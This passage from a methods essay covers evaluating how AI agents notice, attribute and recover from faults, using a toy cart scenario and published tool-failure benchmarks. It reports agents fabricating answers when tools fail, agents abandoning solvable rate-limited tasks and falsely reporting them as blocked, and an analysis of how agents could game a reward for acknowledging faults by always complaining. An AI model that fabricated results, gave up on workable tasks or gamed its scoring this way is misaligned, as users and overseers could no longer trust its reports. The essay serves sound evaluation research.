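One normal move lowers this probability only from 0.5 to 0.41. It falls below 0.05 only after nine normal moves, but the cart reaches the goal after four. An agent that writes "the controls are working again" after one normal move doesn't have enough evidence for that claim. The coder can record such statements in a separate column, with the number of normal moves that preceded each one.

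This intermittent fault also changes what the usual adaptation score can measure. If each order is reversed with probability q, an order to go east moves the cart 1 − 2q columns east on average. With q at 0.3, that is 0.4 columns per order, so the agent should keep ordering east and expect the trip to take longer. Switching to west would suit a permanent swap, but here it would move the cart away from the goal on average. An agent that knew about the fault would also order east, so knowing about it can't restore any lost performance, and the tester can score only whether the agent makes things worse.

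A permanent swap requires the agent to learn a new mapping and keep using it. If the tester permanently drops the commands instead, no mapping helps, and the agent needs another route, another cart or a good reason to stop. Retrying solves neither problem, so permanent faults are the best way to distinguish adaptation from a habit of trying again.

### ToolMaze's four kinds of fault

Zhu and colleagues vary how long a fault lasts separately from how visible it is. They ran nine models on 400 tasks, testing each task with no fault and with each of four kinds of fault. An explicit fault returns an error, and an implicit one returns a well-formed but wrong answer, such as a negative number of items in stock. Either can be transient, affecting only the first call to the tool, or permanent. Agents had up to 25 steps.

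The rows below give the average recovery rates when the prompt included a warning about tool failures. The lower row is the upper row minus the published gaps of 53.75 and 20.54 points.

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.44% | 38.12% |
| Implicit | 27.69% | 17.58% |

Hiding the fault lowered the recovery rate by 54 points for transient faults and 21 points for permanent ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to a floor effect. Agents recovered from only 38.12 percent of explicit permanent faults, so hiding the fault could not have lowered the rate by more than 38.12 points. Relative losses are easier to compare. Hiding the fault removed 66 percent of recoveries from transient faults and 54 percent from permanent ones, a much smaller difference than the point gaps suggest.

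The transient and permanent columns differ in more than persistence. Transient errors carried messages such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable", and permanent ones "Tool Permanently Removed". An agent could therefore tell from the message whether an explicit fault would last, but it would have to find out by trying if the fault was silent. The scoring also differs, because a retry counts as recovery only from a transient fault.

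The averages above hide a difference between explicit and implicit faults in how persistence affects success without the warning. Under explicit faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 49 percent of tasks when the fault was transient and 27 percent when it was permanent. Under implicit faults, it completed 5.75 and 6 percent. Persistence made almost no difference there, presumably because an agent that accepts a wrong answer doesn't call the tool again, so it doesn't benefit when the fault clears. With the warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43.25 percent of tasks with implicit transient faults and 34 percent with implicit permanent ones, compared with 6.75 and 9 percent without it. A tester may therefore find that persistence has no effect under implicit faults simply because the agent never noticed them.

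All these faults corrupt what a tool returns rather than what the agent's action does, which affects how easily an agent can recover by accident. An agent that overlooks a wrong stock figure carries the error into its next step, whereas one that overlooks a single reversed move still sees the cart's new position and corrects the error by routing from there as usual. Silent transient faults could therefore be among the easiest for the cart and still be very hard in ToolMaze.

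### Switching the fault off

Once an agent has adapted, the tester can remove the fault without warning and see how the agent responds. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994) did this with people who had learned to reach while a robot pushed on their hand. When the force suddenly disappeared, their errors roughly mirrored those they had made when it was first applied, as if they were still pushing back. Bastian (2008), in *Understanding sensorimotor adaptation and learning for rehabilitation*, defines adaptation partly by such after-effects and by the need to unlearn the correction afterwards.

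Removing the fault can show whether an agent has learned a specific correction or changed how it acts in general. *Learning to push and learning to move* explains this reasoning for people who press against a surface whose properties change. Restoring the normal surface should make little difference if they reduced their errors by relaxing the arm, but it should cause errors in the opposite direction if they learned a specific correction.

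In the coded cart run, the agent discovers the swap and orders west from step 10. Suppose the tester restores the controls at step 13, when the cart is at (5, 3). The agent orders west again, and this time the cart goes west, to (4, 3). If the agent returns to ordering east at once, it arrives at step 16 instead of step 14. The tester records three things:

- whether the agent overcompensates, by giving a reversed order after the controls are back to normal
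- how many orders it takes to return to normal steering and stay there
- whether it says that the controls have changed back

Overcompensation wastes two steps, but it is a good sign that the agent had adopted the reversed mapping, because an agent that had been retrying until something worked, or had given the job to the second cart, would not overcompensate. The absence of overcompensation is harder to interpret, because a careful agent that had adopted the mapping might test its controls before every move and discover the repair that way.

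A language model's after-effect probably has a different cause from a person's. The sentence "East and west are reversed on my cart" stays in the agent's transcript after it stops being true, and the agent may keep relying on it. To check, the tester can copy the run at step 13 and tell the agent in the copy that someone has repaired the controls. If the agent then orders east at once, it was acting on an outdated belief. If it still orders west, it has failed to use what it was told.

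To test whether the agent notices when the fault is removed, the tester also needs control runs in which the fault stays on at the matching step. An agent that reports a repair in those runs is guessing. The tester can also bring the fault back later to see whether the agent recovers faster the second time. In the walking study, the force returned suddenly for everyone. Participants who had first met it suddenly adapted faster than before, while those who had first met it gradually hardly adapted. An agent that wrote down the right diagnosis the first time has an advantage, so the tester should note whether the diagnosis is still in its transcript.

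### Which scores each combination can support

The grid below applies to the swapped controls, with a second cart available and a limit of 20 steps. In the last row, the agent has to visit other squares first and reaches (4, 3) only at the end of step 16.

| Swap first takes effect | One order | 30 percent of orders | Every order to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, at the west wall | Detection, from one blocked move | Detection, and whether the agent makes things worse | Detection, attribution and recovery, but with no normal moves to compare |
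| Step 6, after three normal eastward moves | Detection, from one reversed move | Detection, and whether the agent makes things worse | Detection, attribution and recovery, with time for a removal test |
| Step 17, with four steps left | Detection only | Detection only | Detection and attribution, but not recovery |

If the swap lasts until the end of the run, an agent that keeps ordering east will have 20 orders reversed in the top row, 15 in the middle row and 4 in the bottom row. If it has a 0.2 probability of noticing each reversal, it would notice the fault in 99, 96 and 59 percent of runs, respectively. Attribution is still possible in the bottom row because ordering the second cart once takes only one step, and the agent can name the cause before the run ends.

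In the middle column, a fair attribution score needs a much longer run. The second cart has to move normally about nine times before the agent can be reasonably sure that an intermittent fault doesn't affect it too, and those tests would use up most of the steps left after exposure.

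## Reading the three scores together

Two cart agents each recover in 50 of 100 runs. One, which I'll call the diagnoser, detects the fault in 90 runs and correctly attributes it to its controls in 80. The other, the retrier, detects the fault in 30, attributes it to its controls in 10, and mostly recovers by repeating its order. (All the numbers about the cart are invented.) The two agents need different repairs, which the recovery rate alone doesn't show.

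### A results table with its denominators

In half the runs, the controls stay swapped to the end. In the other half, the swap clears after reversing three orders. In those runs, an agent that keeps ordering east from (4, 3) moves back to (1, 3) before its orders start to work, and reaches the goal at step 14.

| | Diagnoser | Retrier |
|---|---|---|
| Runs assigned a fault | 110 | 125 |
| Exposed to it | 100 of 110 | 100 of 125 |
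| Noticed | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Correctly blamed the effector | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Recovered | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| – after blaming the effector | 44 of 80 | 7 of 10 |
| – after noticing but not blaming the effector | 4 of 10 | 8 of 20 |
| – without noticing | 2 of 10 | 35 of 70 |
| Recovered when the swap lasted | 25 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Recovered when the swap cleared | 25 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
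| Reported a problem in control runs | 4 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

The diagnoser identified the right cause in 80 runs but still failed in 36 of them, so it probably needs practice with reversed controls, or more steps, rather than better checking. The retrier noticed nothing wrong in 70 runs, so it first needs to check its results. Its 50 percent recovery rate also depends on the mix of faults. If every swap had lasted to the end, the retrier would have recovered in about 12 percent of runs, while the diagnoser would still have recovered in 50 percent.

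The top rows matter because the retrier may have failed in 25 runs before it met the fault, and the figure of 50 of 100 leaves those runs out. Published studies differ on what to do with such runs. Kraishan leaves out trials in which the fault never took effect. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, keep all 2,100 faulted runs, including 118 in which the fault never fired. Readers can convert results from one convention to the other only if the paper reports both counts.

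The table should also include runs that crash. For *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) planned 1,944 runs of agents that handle incidents on a GitLab server, which stores code and tracks issues. The outcomes of 65 runs remained unknown, so Gupta kept them in the count and calculated how much they could change each result. For GPT-4.1, one kind of advice was 1.06 points ahead of a neutral reminder in the pairs of runs with known outcomes. Depending on the unknown outcomes, it could be anywhere from 4.63 points behind to 11.11 points ahead.

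### Why a weighted total hides the difference

Averaging detection, attribution and recovery with equal weights gives the diagnoser (90 + 80 + 50) / 3, or about 73. An agent that noticed the fault in 90 runs, blamed the right cause in 50 and recovered in 80 would also get 73, but it copes well with the fault and is weak at explaining it. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the diagnoser and the retrier tie if all the weight is on recovery, and if the other two scores get any weight, the diagnoser wins by a margin that depends on the weights the tester chose. The total also counts detection twice, since an agent that doesn't notice a fault can't blame anything for it.

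Gupta shows how much a combined criterion can hide. His agents had to read some files, create an issue, write a report, verify the result and return a short structured answer. With the neutral reminder and no fault, GPT-4.1 met all the requirements in only 17 of 32 runs, but it left the server in the correct state in all 32. The other 15 runs failed because the agent skipped required reading, verification and the structured answer. A developer who saw only the 17 might have tried to improve the agent's ability to create files and issues, although it already did this correctly.

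It also helps to separate failures in which the agent admits that it has no answer from those in which it asserts a wrong one. Kaynar and colleagues did this for four agents whose tools returned errors, damaged data or incomplete data. When they stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before each action, fabricated answers rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent. Correct recovery barely changed, from 45.6 to 45.5 percent, so the change would have seemed harmless from the recovery score alone.

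### Comparing agents that noticed with agents that did not

It is tempting to test whether noticing helps by comparing recovery rates in runs with and without it. For the retrier, this comparison finds no benefit at all:

| | Recovered after noticing | Recovered without noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Swap lasted | 5 of 20 | 1 of 30 |
| Swap cleared | 10 of 10 | 34 of 40 |
| All runs | 15 of 30 | 35 of 70 |

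The overall recovery rate is 50 percent whether or not the agent notices the swap. But for each type of swap, the agent recovers more often in runs where it notices than in runs where it doesn't (25 percent against 3 when the swap lasts, and 100 percent against 85 when it clears). The overall rates are equal because a lasting swap gives the agent more wrong moves to notice and is also harder to recover from, so the runs with noticing include more of the hard cases.

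Kraishan found the same pattern in real data. Across all the faults he studied, agents recovered in 55.6 percent of trials in which they had treated the result as a problem, and in 55.7 percent of those in which they had not. But agents noticed a missing tool in 91 percent of trials and recovered from it in only 40 percent, while they noticed a silently corrupted value in 59 percent and recovered from it in 60 percent.

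With the type of fault held fixed, the odds of recovery (recoveries divided by failures) were 1.51 times as high when agents noticed the fault as when they didn't (p = .004). If agents that didn't notice recovered half the time, those that noticed would recover about 60 percent of the time. Holding the model fixed as well reduced the odds ratio to 1.29 (p = .098), which would lower that 60 percent to about 56. Some of the apparent benefit of noticing therefore came from differences between models, and the rest could be chance.

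Even 1.29 is only a rough estimate of the effect of noticing a fault. It may be too high, because some tasks may make a fault both easier to see and easier to repair. It may also be too low, because a wrong value that an agent only reads can spoil its answer without changing the final state that Kraishan scored.

His recovery measure was also noisy. Fault-free runs agreed with each other 63.3 percent of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 41.7 percent for three of the models to 84.4 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning. This random disagreement tends to hide real links between noticing and recovery. It can also make harmless faults look harmful when recovery is compared with a perfect score. Agents recovered from timeouts, renamed parameters and corrupted values in 59 to 60 percent of trials, which was within the normal variation between runs.

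Retry counts can be misread in a similar way. Kaynar and colleagues report that, on persistent faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7.0 percent of runs, compared with 20.7 percent for those that repeated it at most once. But the low-retry group includes the runs with incomplete data, because that fault returns no error and so leaves no visibly failing call to repeat. Incomplete data is also the fault that produces the most fabrication. For refused access alone, fabrication was between 11 and 15 percent however often the agent retried.

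### More replanning without more recovery

Comparing whole models has the same problem. Kraishan matched 450 pairs of trials. In each pair, a reasoning model and its sibling ran on the same task with the same fault.

| Reasoning model minus sibling | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | −9.3 | −14.3 to −5.3 |
| Changed its next action | +10.4 | +5.6 to +15.7 |
| Recovered | −2.4 | −9.3 to +4.5 |

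The data don't show that the loss in noticing cancels the gain in replanning. A changed action may be no better than the original one, and the interval for recovery includes both a moderate loss and a small gain. Qwen accounts for much of the pattern, with noticing 16.6 points lower and replanning 17.8 points higher. DeepSeek-R1, one of the three reasoning models, sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran. The safest conclusion is that replanning can't be used as a measure of either noticing or recovery.

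### A ladder of help

Testers can better identify what an agent lacks by supplying it. They copy each run after the first reversed move and add a different message to each copy. The bottom row comes from matching runs without a fault.

| What the agent is told | Success | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | – |
| Something is wrong | 50% | 10 points |
| Your commands are being altered | 65% | 15 points |
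| East and west are exchanged | 75% | 10 points |
| No fault | 80% | 5 points |

In 10 percent of runs, it seems the agent could have solved the problem if it had known there was one. Knowing that the commands are the cause adds 15 points, so attribution is the most promising place to start. Knowing which commands are exchanged adds another 10. The agent loses the last 5 points to the fault even when it knows exactly what the fault is.

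Each gap can mix different causes of failure. In some runs the agent would neither have noticed the fault nor worked out its source. A warning alone doesn't help in such a run, so the whole gain appears with the message about the commands, even though the agent also needed help with detection. An agent told that something is wrong may also find the cause by itself, and the gain from the warning then includes attribution. The last 5 points include the extra steps caused by the first wrong move, because the fault-free runs never contain that move. The tester can remove their effect from the gap by restoring the controls in one more copy of the saved run.

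Small gaps also take many runs to detect. With 100 independent runs in each row, the 95 percent interval for the first gain is about −4 to 24 points. Using copies of the same runs in each row usually narrows the interval, because the tester can compare the messages run by run.

### What a message does besides inform

Any message may prompt the agent to look again or continue for longer, so the ladder needs a second version that uses a neutral message, such as "Please continue". In an earlier experiment by Gupta, GPT-4o mini met all the requirements in 44 of 144 runs without late feedback and in 93 of 144 when it could receive a neutral message offering another turn. The message contained no diagnosis, but it was sent only when a check had found a problem, so its timing hinted that something was wrong. The agent never received the message in 14 of the 49 extra successes, so other differences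 between the runs contributed too.

Guidance can also make an agent less likely to succeed. In the main experiment, a guided message listed the unfinished steps and ended, "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." GPT-4o mini's success rate was 8.33 points lower with this message than with a neutral one. In 20 pairs of runs, the agent succeeded with the neutral message but failed with the guided one. All 20 pairs involved rate limits of one or five seconds, and in each guided run the agent stopped using its tools and reported that it could not finish. The instruction to report a blocked step is an obvious possible cause, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the rest of the message. In a separate study, GPT-6.1 Sol did 7.91 points worse with guidance, so guidance can hurt stronger models too.

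A revised message, which also told the agent what the server had actually done, raised GPT-4o mini's count of correct final states from 72 to 82 of 96. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 84 of 96 with or without the message, because it already solved every solvable case. A score that stays flat as an agent gets more help can therefore mean that the help is useless or that the agent doesn't need any.

A wrong message is another good control. *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026) compared help matched to the diagnosed failure with mismatched help and a general list of advice. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps, agents completed 70.24 percent of tasks with matched help, 64.88 percent with mismatched help and 61.90 percent with the general list. The intervals overlap, so the ranking is tentative, but without the mismatched condition, the whole 8-point lead over general advice would have seemed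 to come from correct diagnosis. For the cart, the tester could falsely tell the agent in one copy that the floor slopes. If the agent does as well with that message as with the true one, the content of the message probably isn't what helped.

### ToolBench-X and the claim about diagnosis

*Beyond Function Calling* presents the best-known figures on how much a diagnosis helps an agent. Its benchmark, ToolBench-X, published in June 2026, contains 1,106 tasks that have faulty tools but can still be solved. On a subset of 200 tasks, five models retried the tasks they had failed, either with a hint about the problem or with ten extra rounds and no hint. Hints raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 points, while extra rounds alone raised it by 3.5 to 11.5. GPT-5.4-Mini, for example, reached 84 percent with hints and 52 percent with extra rounds.

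*Beyond Function Calling* claims that diagnosis is the main bottleneck, largely on the basis of this comparison, which does rule out a simple shortage of time. But a hint gives the agent both detection (that there is a fault) and attribution (what the fault is), and may also give it part of the remedy.

The published prompts help separate these a little. Agents given extra rounds already learn from their prompt that the earlier attempt failed, which is close to the cart message "something is wrong". The modest gain from extra rounds therefore suggests that a warning alone helps little on these tasks. Most of the hint's advantage must come from naming the fault, suggesting a remedy, or some other difference between the conditions, such as the rule that limits agents without hints to one unguided retry per failed tool. Another prompt requires agents to reuse values exactly unless a hint requires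 them to convert the format, which implies that some hints prescribe a step.

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, separated the location of an error from its remedy. Two small models planned moves in 50 text adventure games, with up to four attempts at each. When the game rejected a command, the program returned one of these messages:

| Feedback after a rejected command | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved | Llama-3.1-8B solved |
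|---|---|---|
| The original error | 28% | 16% |
| Where the plan failed and which command failed | 36% | 18% |
| The same, with a list of commands that would work there | 70% | 58% |

The list of valid commands produced most of the gain. These models had made their own mistakes and already had an error message, so the result doesn't transfer directly to silent faults. But it shows that a hint containing a remedy can help a great deal when a more precise description of the error barely helps.

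In other studies, repairs failed even after a correct diagnosis. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, tested methods for repairing an online shop built from many small services. When a method correctly named both the faulty service and the type of fault, it still chose an invalid repair in 39.5 to 62.0 percent of cases. A typical mistake was to restart a service when the fault lay in how it looked up the addresses of other services. In *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026), a system for repairing failed software tasks diagnosed 65 percent of 257 failures correctly but recovered only 22 percent. On a separate set of tasks, the system and its strongest rival each diagnosed 44.9 percent of failures, but the system recovered 31 percent of the failures and the rival recovered 16 percent.

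Much of this disagreement depends on how much a diagnosis includes. "Your commands are being altered" is a correct diagnosis that still leaves the cart agent with work to do, whereas "east and west are exchanged" practically gives it the remedy. If both count as diagnosis, diagnosis will look like the bottleneck in most tests. The two have separate rows in the ladder, which avoids this problem.

ToolBench-X also contains a fault close to a corrupted action. In its "invocation errors", the agent picks the right tool, but something between the agent and the tool drops, renames or shortens information in the call. All twelve models scored lowest in this category, between 12.7 and 35.3 percent. They scored between 33 and 75 percent when a tool returned the right value in an unexpected format. *Beyond Function Calling* suggests that models are better at interpreting results than at producing correct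 calls, but by its definition of an invocation error, the damage can happen after the agent has made its call. An agent that doesn't consider this possibility may well keep correcting a call that was never wrong. The low scores don't prove that these faults are the hardest, because each category uses different tasks and the paper gives no fault-free scores by category.

### More tasks or more repeats

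The tester should repeat every task in every condition, including the one without a fault, but has to allow for the likeness between runs of the same task. The usual correction divides the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how alike runs of the same task are, from 0 (no more alike than other runs) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.3, ten runs of each of 20 tasks are worth about 54 independent runs, and two runs of each of 100 tasks are worth about 154. Both designs use 200 runs.

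Kraishan had 374 trials with a silently corrupted value, but they came from only 24 tasks. If the trials had been independent, the interval for his 58.8 percent detection rate would have been about 10 points wide. Resampling whole tasks made it 25.5 points wide. A cart tester who resamples tasks should include all the runs from every condition each time a task is drawn, so that comparisons between rows of the ladder stay paired.

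With very few tasks, resampling becomes unreliable too. Gupta warns that intervals based on his six or nine related tasks can be unstable or have zero width. His test of the harmful guided message gave p = .016 when he treated nine tasks as independent, and p = .25 when he grouped them into three families of similar incidents. The test reverses the signs of the groups' results in every possible combination. Three groups allow only eight combinations, so a two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/8, or .25, however strong the effect.

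### Training agents to acknowledge faults

Once a score exists, developers may train on it, and acknowledgment is the easiest of the scores to raise without improving anything else. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for reporting a problem in a faulty run and loses c points for reporting one in a fault-free run. If a share f of the training runs contain faults, an agent that complains in every run earns on average

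f − (1 − f)c

An agent that never complains scores zero. An agent that always complains scores higher than that whenever c, the penalty for a false complaint, is less than f / (1 − f), where f is the fraction of runs with faults. For silence to score higher, the penalty must exceed 1 point when half of the runs have faults and 9 points when 90 percent do. An accurate agent would outscore both, but accuracy is harder to learn.

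Real faults are usually much rarer than planted ones. If 10 in 1,000 runs contain a fault, an agent that reports 90 percent of faults and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of normal runs will make 9 correct reports and 99 wrong ones, and its owner will soon stop reading its reports.

False alarms can also lead a system to reject correct answers. Kaynar and colleagues had a second model supervise their agents and reject suspicious answers. In an early version, the supervisor judged whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones. They then had a program check most answers against what the tools had returned, and let the agent revise a rejected answer. This version raised correct recovery from 45.6 to 56.3 percent overall. For Claude Haiku 4.5, however, it lowered correct recovery by 5.7 points while reducing fabrication by 6.9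 points.

It is safer to reward an agent for telling faulty runs from fault-free ones than for the number of problems it reports. The tester should also keep some kinds of fault out of training. If acknowledgment rises from 30 to 90 percent after training, the alarm rate in control runs will show whether the agent now reports problems more often even when there is no fault. The ladder offers another check, because an agent that has learned to notice faults should gain almost nothing from being told that something is wrong. If that message still adds 10 points, the agent's own reports aren't helping it the way noticing would.
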